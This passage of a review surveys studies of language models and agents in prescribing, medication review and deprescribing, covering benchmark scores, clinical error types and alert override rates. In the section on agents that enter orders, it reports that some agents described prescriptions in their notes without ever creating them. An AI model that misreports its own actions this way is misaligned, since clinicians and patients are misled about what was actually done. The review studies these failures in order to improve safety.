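In the first, GPT-4o had to list every form and strength sold in the United States for each of 290 drugs. Its list was fully correct for 138 of them (47.6%). Across all the drugs, it left out 358 of the 2,088 products in the reference database and listed 330 that did not exist. It therefore found about 83% of the real products, and about 16% of the products it listed were invented. (The study's own accuracy figure of 65.6% is lower because it appears to count omissions against the model twice.) The model averaged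 0.79 errors for drugs with fewer than five products and 6.08 for those with more than ten, which also offer the most ways to choose the wrong product.

The second test asked for a complete order sentence for each of 38 drugs, given only the drug's name and five examples of the format. Two pharmacists graded the answers. Six orders contained a drug error, eight had unsuitable or non-standard abbreviations, and 25 had neither problem. The six drug errors are instructive:

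- For bupropion, an antidepressant, the model ordered a 150 mg immediate-release tablet, which does not exist.
- For diltiazem, a heart drug, it combined the immediate-release form with the twice-daily schedule of the slow-release form.
- It ordered hydralazine, for blood pressure, less often than the drug requires.
- For a diarrhoea medicine it gave a dose that needs two tablets and told the patient to take one.
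- It ordered a puff from an inhaler that delivers dry powder, and it left the strength off an eye drop.

The diltiazem error would be more likely to reach a patient than the bupropion error. No pharmacy can dispense a tablet that doesn't exist, so the bupropion order would at least prompt a phone call. The diltiazem order lists a real product and a familiar schedule, so the pharmacist would have to know the drug to object. Making the model choose from a list of real products would prevent errors like the bupropion one, but not errors like the diltiazem one.

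In the third test, GPT-4o had to find the interacting pair, if there was one, in each of 83 lists of three to six medicines. It averaged 54.7% correct without web access and 69.2% with one web search. But on lists with no interaction, its median score fell from 100% to 40% with the search. The search made it better at finding interactions but much worse at recognising when there were none, which would add to alert fatigue. A maintained interaction database is a better source, and Henry and colleagues used one as their answer key.

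These results come from an older model without a drug database, so they are a poor estimate of how a well-built system would perform today. However, other researchers have found the same kind of error. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing exam for pharmacists, several models invented drug names, doses or side effects when the questions were obscure. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can recognise a made-up medicine when given its name. This matters because misspelt and misheard names are common in referral letters and phone messages, and a model that accepts one may then supply a dose for it.

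### Models against pharmacists

Pharmacists also make mistakes when they work from memory, so a model's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 did much worse than pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions, with a mean score of 5.23 against 9.90. Results from RxBench, Yang and colleagues' own test, suggest that the better models of the following year matched pharmacists, at least under test conditions.

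RxBench contains 2,259 questions from textbooks for training clinical pharmacists. Yang and colleagues tested 18 models from late 2024 to mid-2025 on these questions. They then gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three Chinese hospitals, who had two hours and no reference books.

| Type of question | Best model | Pharmacists, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 51 with one right answer | 94% correct (Grok-4) | 83% to 90% |
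| 10 with several right answers | 80% fully correct (Qwen3-235B) | 20% to 23% |
| 39 short answers, maximum score 1 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.245 to 0.322 |

Grok-4's lead on the first type is small, with 48 questions right against an average of 46 for the most senior pharmacists. The much larger gap on the second type is based on only ten questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. The pharmacists' F1 scores, which give partial credit, were much better at 0.74 to 0.77, so they usually found most of the right options.

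The short-answer questions most closely resemble real work. The model or pharmacist read a patient's details and a prescription, named the type of error and proposed a remedy. An answer that named the wrong type of error scored zero. The best model earned less than half of the available marks, and GPT-4o scored 0.230, lower than the pharmacists.

A closed-book exam also favours the models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists normally look things up and that most specialise in one field. Some of the textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. RxBench supports using a good model as a second check on prescriptions, but it doesn't show that a model does better than a pharmacist with a reference book and a telephone.

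In this test, a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, scored nearly 30% higher on short answers after training on 2,547 similar questions, and overtook the much larger models. But the training questions came from the same kind of textbook as the test, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format. Medical training helped far less in RxEval, which uses hospital records. The three medically trained models scored at most 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the general models they were based on.

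### Risks in the patient's history

A textbook question tends to point to the problem, but in a consultation the crucial fact may be an old heart condition that the patient mentions while describing something else. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice such facts in 2,443 simulated conversations between doctor and patient. In 1,063 of them, the patient had a condition that ruled out an otherwise suitable drug (a contraindication), and in the other 1,380 the patient took a medicine that interacted with such a drug. The model had to choose between three drugs: one unrelated to the complaint, one that would treat it but was unsafe for this patient, and one that was safe and effective.

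| Model | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Average of all eight models | 44.2% | 28.2% |

On interactions, the average model scored below the 33% expected from guessing. The models may have chosen the unsafe drug because it matched the symptoms.

The answer key may also partly explain the low scores. Software generated the conversations, and GPT-4 scored them for realism. For the safe drug, the software picked another treatment for the same complaint whose entry in the researchers' database didn't list the relevant risk. A drug can carry a risk that the database doesn't list, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. The low scores are a warning about older models, but 28% isn't a reliable estimate of how often even those models would choose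 safely.

RxEval has a firmer basis and tests newer models. Chen and colleagues took 1,547 prescribing decisions from the records of 584 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. Each question gives the patient's history, allergies and home medicines, then the test results and treatments up to the time of the decision. The model must select every medicine that the doctors ordered next, with its dose and route, from a list that also contains five wrong options.

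A language model created the wrong options by altering the reasoning behind real prescriptions. It first wrote out the reasoning, for example that the patient has pneumonia, is allergic to penicillin and therefore needs levofloxacin. It then dropped or changed one step. Without the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate would be the obvious choice, so including it as a wrong option catches models that overlook the allergy. A doctor reviewed 95 of these wrong options and judged 96.8% of them clearly inappropriate for the patient and the rest debatable.

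GPT-5, from 2025, selected exactly the right set of medicines in 48.7% of questions, the best result of the 16 models. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 47.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.1% and GPT-4o 21.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score, 77.1 out of 100, because it found more of the right medicines than the GPT models, but on average nearly a quarter of the medicines it selected were traps. Accuracy also fell as orders grew longer. GPT-5 was exactly right in 69% of questions with one correct medicine and in 6% of those with seven or more.

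The individual mistakes show two weaknesses. The models sometimes chose a drug that conflicted with a fact in the record. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a documented heparin allergy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. In other cases, the models failed to draw a necessary conclusion. GPT-5.4 ordered intravenous magnesium although a high creatinine result meant that the patient's kidneys might not clear it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated high blood pressure with labetalol when the cause was alcohol withdrawal.

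Oversights are much easier to fix than failures of reasoning. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of their allergy errors, but about one in seven remained. Ordinary software can compare every order with the allergy list, so there's little reason to leave that check to a language model alone. Failures of reasoning have no such simple remedy, because the record doesn't contain the conclusion the model should have reached.

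### What exam questions leave out

RxEval still supplies the patient's history in one document and includes the right answer in a list of options, but a prescriber often has neither. The most recent kidney test may be eight months old, and the right next step may be to order another before prescribing. None of these multiple-choice tests gives credit for asking a question, so a model that always picks an option can do well on them.

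They also test whether a model can recognize a correct prescription more than whether it can write one. RxEval's options already contain a dose, so the model never has to calculate one and cannot make a unit error like the one with the potassium solution. Writing the order, choosing the product and deciding when to repeat a blood test are also untested. Finding a problem is also easier than solving it. In the NHS study by Normand and colleagues, the model flagged every patient who had a problem but got all the issues and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients.

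Most of the scores also treat every mistake alike, so forgetting a laxative costs a model as much as adding a second anticoagulant.

Finally, a real request may contain a mistake, unlike an exam question, which is written by someone who knows the answer. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models do not reliably resist illogical requests even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw.

### Clinicians working with a model

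Most current systems advise a clinician who makes the decision, so their combined performance matters more than the model's performance alone. The clinician may catch the model's errors, or may accept bad advice that she would not have thought of herself.

The largest study of this kind, *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to a language model that reviewed their work during the consultation, and they made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in how they said they were doing soon afterwards.

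The 13% is a relative reduction, so clinicians with the model made 87 treatment errors for every 100 made by those without it. Treatment errors include more than prescribing errors, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect on medicines. The lack of a clear difference in how patients felt doesn't rule out a benefit, because many complaints in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and slow kidney damage from a drug won't show up in an early follow-up call. The study is good evidence that a model can improve clinicians' decisions in a working clinic. Finding out whether fewer patients come to harm as a result would take a longer study, probably one that counts adverse drug events.

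A 2025 study by Ong and colleagues looked more directly at prescription errors, comparing pharmacists, a model, and the two together. The model used retrieval, looking up reference material before answering. A 2024 version of the work, summarised by Yang and colleagues, used 23 complex cases containing 61 prescription errors. A pharmacist working with the model reached an accuracy of 54.1%, or about 33 of the 61.

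The cases were deliberately difficult, so that figure is weak evidence about everyday prescriptions. It is still evidence against assuming that a human and a model together will catch nearly every problem. If both overlook the same subtle problem, the second check adds nothing, and studies have to test the pair together to measure how often that happens.

### Agents that enter orders

Since 2025, researchers have also tested agents that create the order themselves, using copies of real records from which they have removed patients' identities.

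MedAgentBench was the first widely used test. It contains 300 tasks written by two doctors and the records of 100 Stanford patients. An agent can search for patients, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures and medication orders, and can add new entries for the last three. It has eight steps to finish each task. Of the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best, completing 69.67% of all tasks but only 54% of those that involved changing the record. Many failures were errors of format rather than medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash issued invalid commands in 54% of cases, and other models wrote a full sentence instead of the required number.

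Those scores barely measure prescribing. Only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which added 15 more potassium and magnesium tasks for that reason. The test server also acknowledges each order without saving it, so an agent cannot check the record afterwards for mistakes in what it ordered.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice, and 26 of them are mainly about prescribing. The agent has 14 tools, whose uses include reading clinical notes and social history and creating prescriptions, referrals, test orders, appointments and messages. A typical task takes 27 tool calls. The server saves everything, and the grading software then searches the record for an order with the right drug,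 dose and frequency.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed 46.3% of all tasks and 41.0% of the prescribing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second on prescribing with 28.2%. To complete a task, an agent must pass every checkpoint, and tasks average nearly seven, so an agent can write a good prescription and still fail because its note is incomplete. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.5 would succeed in all of three attempts on only 28% of tasks.

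Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best F1 score on RxEval, completed 5.1% of the prescribing tasks. GPT-5.4, which had a similar exact-match score on RxEval, completed 26.9%. Choosing well from a list evidently does not reliably predict whether a model can find the relevant facts in a record, decide on a treatment and enter it.

About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. The two best models seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often, their answer was broadly correct but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. For methotrexate, such an omission could mean a correct prescription without the accompanying blood tests.

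When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they described the order in their note but never created it. This error is dangerous because a doctor who reads the note will believe that the patient has a prescription when the pharmacy has received nothing. Software could catch many of these cases by comparing the orders named in the note with those in the record.

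In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the records of a 69-year-old woman with a form of adrenal insufficiency in which the body still makes aldosterone, the hormone that regulates salt. It mistook her condition for the form in which aldosterone is lacking and recommended fludrocortisone to replace it. She did not need the drug, which can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and cause fluid overload. The agent also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not order one.

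The agents in this test had no calculator, drug database or interaction checker, all of which a hospital could supply. Liu and colleagues want to add drug databases, among other tools. The results may therefore understate how well a complete system can handle doses and interactions, although a database would not have corrected the adrenal diagnosis.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on different tasks using patient data. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the 75 tasks and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%. The tasks include interpreting scans, searching records and finding errors in hospital data, but none of the nine categories involves entering an order.

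## Reviewing all of a patient's medicines

The woman's new methotrexate prescription can be correct in every detail and still be part of a treatment that no longer suits her. A pharmacist who checks one prescription mostly assumes that the patient's other medicines are appropriate. In a medication review, every medicine is open to question, including those the patient has taken for years without trouble.

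Her ibuprofen, for example, interacts with her apixaban and methotrexate, and can harm her kidneys in combination with ramipril. An interaction checker would show three warnings, one for each pair of drugs. A reviewer would notice that ibuprofen is involved in all three, and would then have to find another treatment for her pain, since she presumably bought it because paracetamol wasn't enough.

The treatments for her conditions can also conflict. Ramipril and bisoprolol protect her heart but lower her blood pressure, which could make her dizzy. If she falls while taking apixaban, she could bleed badly. Most guidelines cover one disease at a time and give little help with such conflicts.

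Whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms also depends on the patient's frailty and goals. Atorvastatin prevents heart attacks and strokes over many years, so it makes much less sense for a woman dying of cancer than for one who can expect to live another fifteen years. The benefits of strict blood sugar control also come slowly, while too much insulin can injure a frail patient within hours.

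A review may therefore end with the patient taking fewer medicines. Deprescribing means reducing or stopping, under supervision, medicines whose likely harms outweigh their likely benefits. It requires weighing benefits and risks for the individual, deciding with the patient, and following up, according to *Artificial intelligence tool utilization in deprescribing practices among community pharmacists in Jordan*. The need is widespread among older people. *Optimizing Medication Use in Older Adults in Primary Care*, a systematic review, cites research in which a third of people aged 65 or over regularly took five or more medicines, and a pooled estimate from 17 countries that 36.7% of older people took at least one potentially inappropriate medicine. But the number of medicines doesn't show whether a regimen is appropriate, as *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice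 guidelines* points out, so all eight of the woman's prescribed medicines may be justified.

### Testing a model on NHS records

In an NHS study published in December 2025, Normand and colleagues described in unusual detail how a language model fails at this task. They had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The general practice records alone had a median of 666 coded events per patient.

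The researchers first tried to take the correct answers from patient records, where English practices use codes for the outcome of a medication review, such as a recommendation to stop a drug. But 30.8% of medicines changed within three months of reviews coded as finding a problem, and 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. Because the codes could not supply the correct answers, a clinician with expertise in medication safety had to assess each patient's case.

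The researchers chose 300 of the 200,000 patients whose records they had searched with fixed rules:

- 100 met at least one of the ten rules
- 100 met none of the rules but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with the practice
- 100 met none of the rules, and the model had flagged half of them as needing a change

They excluded 23 patients whose data were too poor, which left 277.

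The model, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025 and ran on computers inside the secure research environment. It worked from the coded history alone, without clinical notes, a drug reference or guidelines, and had to answer in one pass.

The model broke some of the instructions in its prompt. According to the prompt, two prescriptions for the same drug often make up one dose, and a very frail patient may not need preventive medicines. The model also had to recommend specific actions. "Stop diltiazem" was acceptable, but "Review cardiac medications" was too vague, and referring the patient to a specialist was not enough on its own.

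### From finding a problem to solving it

The clinician graded the model's answers at three levels: whether it flagged a patient who had a problem, whether it got all of that patient's problems right, and whether it proposed the right action. The clinician graded an answer at the next level only if it had passed the previous one.

| Level | Patients assessed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a patient with a problem | 206 | 206 (100%) |
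| Got all the problems right | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Proposed the right action | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |
| Left a patient without a problem alone | 71 | 59 (83.1%) |

The model was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but 59 of those 130 needed no change. Among the 206 patients who needed a change, it was fully correct for 71 (34%), which is the more relevant figure for a practice that wants help with difficult patients.

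Many of the other answers were partly useful. At the second level, the model never got a patient's problems completely wrong. For 57 patients it listed both correct and false problems, and for 28 it listed only correct problems but missed at least one. At the third level, 46 proposed actions were partly correct and four were wrong. Missed problems are harder for a clinician to catch than false ones, as with omissions from a medication list.

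### Why the advice was wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five causes.

| Cause | Failures | The model's advice in one case | What the clinician wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was uncertain | 51 | Withhold methotrexate from a patient who also took naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller | Ask the rheumatologist, because the disease could flare up |
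| Standard rules that did not fit the patient | 49 | Restart four heart medicines that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier | Leave them off as part of end-of-life care |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Stop the smaller of two ramipril tablets, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, as a duplicate | Keep both, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as if it contained the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel | Use the correct ingredient |
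| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once in a woman of 76 with cognitive impairment | Reduce it over several weeks |

In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model recommended an action before anyone had gathered the information needed to decide on it. One woman's record listed a pregnancy from five months earlier and a current prescription for the contraceptive pill. The model advised stopping the pill immediately, but she might no longer have been pregnant, and the right first step was to ask her.

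The prompt probably made this worse, as Normand and colleagues acknowledge. They asked for decisive answers so that the model wouldn't tell everyone to seek medical advice. But in the methotrexate case, the clinician wanted the model to seek a specialist's advice, which is close to what the prompt discouraged.

Applying rules too rigidly can lead to too little treatment as well as too much. A 68-year-old man was taking the full dose of apixaban and had a creatinine level of 135 micromoles per litre, a sign of reduced kidney function. The model recommended a lower dose, but the guidelines require a second risk factor, such as being at least 80 or weighing 60 kg or less. The lower dose would have given him less protection against a stroke. The model also missed chances to deprescribe. For an 87-year-old man with dementia who was receiving palliative care, it correctly identified a duplicate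 prescription and an interaction that could contribute to his falls, but it did not flag his statin for review.

A model that misunderstands how the NHS works could be more dangerous than the ramipril case suggests. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her practice record, and the model recommended starting it urgently. She could not have survived without insulin, so she must have been getting it elsewhere, probably from a hospital that supplied her pump. If a doctor had followed the advice without asking her, she could have ended up with two supplies of insulin.

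Of the 25 factual errors, 11 were thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines and five were invented ingredients. Three of those five involved Monomil XL, which the model treated as containing clopidogrel, a calcium-channel blocker or an opioid, depending on the patient. Other errors concerned how drugs work, such as treating ibuprofen gel as no safer than the tablets, although the body absorbs much less of the drug from a gel.

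Stopping a medicine too early can leave a gap in treatment. A 27-year-old woman with severe obesity was taking a combined contraceptive pill, which the model considered less effective at her weight. It advised stopping the pill and then discussing other methods, but she needed to agree on a replacement first to avoid being left without contraception.

Overall, 153 failures concerned the patient's context and 25 concerned facts, a ratio of about six to one. The categories are imprecise, because nine of the failures classed as overconfidence were missed problems, such as methotrexate without folic acid. If all nine counted as factual errors, contextual failures would still outnumber factual ones by about four to one.

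This limits what a better drug database can achieve. It would have corrected the ingredients of Monomil XL, but it could not have shown that a patient was close to death or that a hospital supplied her insulin.

However, "context" covers both cases where the model lacked information, as with the insulin, and cases where it had the information but didn't use it. For example, a 95-year-old man had prescriptions for two similar blood-pressure drugs, ramipril and quinapril, and a note on his record explained that ramipril was a temporary substitute during a shortage. The model still reported a dangerous duplicate. It also misread the two ramipril strengths, although the prompt had warned it about prescriptions of this kind. A stronger model might avoid these mistakes with the same records, but in the insulin case the model would have needed to ask a question or have access to another system.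 The study doesn't count the two kinds of case separately.

### How harmful the advice was

Using the WHO scale, a clinician predicted that the faulty advice would cause no harm in 48.3% of failures, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death.

The severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. She had recently started verapamil, which can worsen heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. Its recommendation did not account for the fact that the verapamil was probably prescribed to control her heart rate. The prompt had also used "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer for a different drug combination. One case cannot establish that the example caused the error, but developers should be wary of using a risky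 action as an example of a good answer in a prompt.

The rate of moderate or worse harm was roughly one in 20 patients reviewed. The sample contained many difficult cases, so the rate might be lower in an ordinary practice. But Normand and colleagues note that reviews mostly adjust long-term treatment, where an error may do less damage than in an emergency. The low rate of severe harm is therefore weak evidence about how safe the same model would be at other prescribing tasks.

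### Complex patients and repeated runs

The model did worse with more complex patients. Normand and colleagues calculated a score between 0 and 1 that combined the problems found and the action proposed. It averaged 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. These three measures rise together, and none had a clear effect after the researchers adjusted for the other two.

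Complexity explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a practice could not make the system safe just by restricting it to patients with few medicines. The scoring method may also account for part of the decline. The model received full marks for a patient with no problems if it raised no issues, and such patients are probably more common among those taking few medicines.

Results varied widely when the same record was reviewed repeatedly. A second language model scored the ten runs on each record against the clinician's findings, and the gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55 on the same 0 to 1 range. Only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent results. The scoring model's grades varied much less when it graded the same answer repeatedly, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

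When the first run flagged a patient, later runs flagged the same patient 96.4% of the time, but when it found nothing to change, later runs found nothing again only 62.9% of the time. A practice that repeated the review every month would therefore get new warnings about patients whose records had not changed. Sensitivity would probably also fall from 100% in a second run, since a re-flagging rate of 96.4% implies that the model would miss about seven of the 206 patients with problems.

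The ethnicity test was more reassuring. The researchers made three copies of each record, identical except for a line describing the patient as White, Asian or Black, and ran each copy three times. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, with no significant difference. This is good evidence that the label itself did not make the model's advice better or worse overall. But the rest of the record stayed the same, so the test can't show whether the system works less well for groups whose records are less complete.

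### How far to trust the results

The biggest weakness is that the answer key came from a single clinician who could see the model's answers. Normand and colleagues used the repeated runs to estimate how much this mattered. If the clinician's verdicts were right, the model's consistency across runs implied that a new run would be about 87.8% accurate at deciding whether a patient had a problem. The run the clinician saw scored 95.7%. The 7.9-percentage-point difference suggests that seeing the answers made the clinician more likely to agree with them.

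At least one of the clinician's verdicts looks wrong. The model advised a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the clinician objected that her ten-year risk was only 7.8%, below the 10% treatment threshold. UK guidance uses that threshold for people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease and recommends a statin for those who do. The model's 20 mg dose was lower than the guidance normally recommends for such patients, but it was right to advise a statin. A second reviewer might have caught this and allowed the study to measure how often experts disagree.

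Clinicians probably disagree quite often. Among 73 patients who met one of eight established safety rules, the clinician thought the hazard identified by the rule needed action in only 51. The clinician agreed with the rule in every case of an anti-inflammatory painkiller prescribed to someone with a peptic ulcer, but in only half of the cases where a patient on methotrexate had no recorded liver test. The study had no second clinician review the same records under the same rules. Getting every problem and action right is a strict requirement, and a good pharmacist might not have scored anywhere near 100% either.

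The model was also at a disadvantage because it had only coded data. A doctor's notes might have explained why a patient stopped four heart medicines or who supplied the insulin. The clinician saw the same data, so some of the clinician's explanations were informed guesses too.

Finally, gpt-oss-120b is well behind the best current models. The researchers chose from open-weight models because the records could not leave the secure environment, and they had less than a month to run the study after settling its design. The average automated score for gpt-oss-120b was 0.459, clearly above the 0.334 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Medical training raised the score of Google's 27B Gemma model from 0.196 to 0.239, still much lower than that of gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss-120b was allowed more reasoning, its score fell to 0.435.

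The automated scores slightly favour the main model, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on its answers. Another model would lose marks for finding a real problem that both the main model and the clinician had missed. The 46.9% is therefore best read as a result for one model working with limited information in 2025. The list of failures should stay useful for longer, because developers can use it to test newer systems.

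### Comparing models with pharmacists and doctors

*Conducting Medication Reviews*, a Dutch study by ten Hoope, Marongiu and colleagues, tested GPT-4-Turbo against 51 earlier reviews of older people's medicines by a hospital pharmacist and a specialist in geriatric medicine. Because these reviews already existed, the model's answers could not have influenced them. The model was given guidelines on treating patients with many medicines and the same patient data that the clinicians had used. Two pharmacists compared the model's recommendations with the clinicians'.

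The clinicians made 183 recommendations and the model made 202, but agreement between them was only 27.7%. An expert team judged 84 of the model's recommendations (about four in ten) incorrect. The model also made 19 valid recommendations that the clinicians had missed.

The model was much better at organising information than at adapting advice to a patient. It linked medicines to the right diagnosis in 86.4% of cases but chose suitable target values for laboratory tests in only 46.7%. This fits the pattern in the NHS study, even though the model had guidelines this time. The model was GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2023, so the error rate is a poor guide to current models even though the study appeared in 2026.

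*Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems* (2026) takes a similar approach in haematology, examining agreement between language models and clinical pharmacists. Patients with blood disorders are a demanding test because a drug that suppresses the bone marrow may be a mistake in most people but the intended treatment for someone with leukaemia.

However, agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, because the 19 valid recommendations that the Dutch clinicians had missed would count as disagreements, just like the 84 incorrect ones. Researchers need to judge each disagreement separately, as ten Hoope and colleagues did, to tell whether a model adds anything.

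A language model may add more when a pharmacist uses it. The published version of the study by Ong and colleagues, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, expanded the test to 40 cases containing 90 errors and other drug-related problems. Pharmacists who worked with the model were 32% more accurate at identifying the problems than pharmacists alone, and also did better than the model alone. Together they still missed a third of the problems that could cause serious harm. The cases were written descriptions, so neither the pharmacists nor the model had to find the relevant facts in a long record.

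### Finding medicines to stop

The reason for a prescription is often in the clinical notes, which the model in the NHS study didn't have. *RxReduce* (Michaels, Evans and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that reads them. It covers only proton pump inhibitors, drugs such as omeprazole that reduce stomach acid. Doctors often start them in hospital for a short-term reason, and patients then keep taking them for years.

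The agent works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each note and decides whether it contains anything relevant to these drugs.
2. A search tool retrieves the most relevant notes, because a long hospital stay can produce thousands, far more than the model can read at once.
3. The agent checks the patient's diagnoses, details of the hospital stay and retrieved notes in turn, and keeps a log of what it finds.
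4. It applies a published deprescribing guideline and recommends continuing, reducing or stopping the drug, with references to the evidence.

Michaels and colleagues tested the agent on 43 cases, six of them invented and the rest from real patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The agent chose correctly in 37 of the 43 and had an F1 score of 0.84. The score was 0.70 when it had only the original notes and 0.66 when it had only the summaries. The summaries evidently helped the search tool find the right notes but left out details needed for the decision.

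The test had only 43 cases, and the researchers used the same cases to choose the best of three designs and to calculate its final score, so the score would probably be lower for new patients. They used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the current best models. Still, each recommendation refers to the notes it is based on, so a clinician can check it.

An incomplete medication list can still mislead such an agent. Under the guideline, a person at risk of bleeding who takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller long term has a reason to continue a proton pump inhibitor. If the woman took omeprazole and nobody had recorded her ibuprofen, the agent could recommend stopping the omeprazole even though it was protecting her stomach.

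Reviewing a whole regimen is harder, because stopping one medicine can affect whether the patient should take another. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a broader system in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*. A later review, *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration*, concludes that the system can identify medicines to consider stopping but has limits in complex cases.

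Even accurate suggestions may not change what patients take. *Deprescribing in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial in Brazil in which all the doctors received training and some also received a decision-support program on a tablet. Three months later, 31% of patients whose doctors had the program still had at least one potentially inappropriate prescription, compared with 32% of patients whose doctors had only the training. The program was not a language model, but a better program would face the same obstacles if doctors lack the time to discuss a change or patients don't want it.

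Stopping more medicines also does not guarantee better health. The Jordanian study of community pharmacists cites evidence that deprescribing programmes reduce the number of medicines people take but have less consistent effects on falls, hospital admissions, deaths and quality of life. An AI system that counts every stopped medicine as a success could therefore do harm without anyone noticing.

Asking patients how they feel is a more direct measure. *A better system* describes a trial in British general practice of ADRe, a structured profile of possible side effects. In the group that used it, 27 patients averaged 14.4 problems each at the start and 11.4 when they completed the profile again. Twenty of them improved substantially in clinical terms. One was less tired after stopping gabapentin and chlorphenamine, and another slept properly again after stopping duloxetine. A model that reads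 only coded records would have been unlikely to find either problem unless someone had asked the patient and recorded the answer.

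## Alerts and why clinicians override them

Hospitals and family doctors were using fixed-rule software to check prescriptions long before language models existed, and clinicians dismiss most of its warnings. A language model that flags patients or drafts orders needs attention from the same busy clinicians, so the history of ignored alerts is a good guide to what could go wrong with it.

### How an alert fires

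Suppose the woman is back on methotrexate and develops a urinary infection, and a doctor prescribes trimethoprim, the antibiotic that is dangerous with methotrexate.

1. The doctor enters the order. The software converts the drug's name into a code and collects the other medicines and allergies on her record.
2. It looks up each pair of drugs in a knowledge base, a database of rules. One new drug added to eight creates eight new pairs. Another rule compares the dose with a permitted range.
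3. Methotrexate with trimethoprim matches a rule, and the rule has a severity rating, such as minor, moderate or major. The hospital's settings determine which ratings lead to a warning.
4. A warning appears on the doctor's screen.
5. The doctor cancels the order, changes it or overrides the alert, often choosing a reason from a menu, and the software records the response.

Some warnings are easy to miss, while others interrupt the doctor's work. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a survey study from a Sydney hospital, describes alerts that blocked the order until the doctor acknowledged them. The hospital switched on every type of medication alert its system offered, but soon had to limit them to severe ones.

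The woman's ibuprofen would trigger no warning if it were still missing from her medication list, but the amlodipine her doctor stopped last year could still trigger several.

Severity ratings also vary between database suppliers. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three interaction databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One listed 766 interactions and rated 343 (45%) as major, while another listed 1,172 and rated only 64 (5.5%) as major. A hospital that showed only major interactions could cut its warnings by about four-fifths by switching from the first database to the second, without anyone deciding which warnings its doctors need.

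### How often clinicians override, and whether they are right

Clinicians override about four in five drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

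*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides.

The recorded reasons don't explain much either. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1%. Doctors can select either reason with one click, whether or not they then monitor the patient or adjust the dose.

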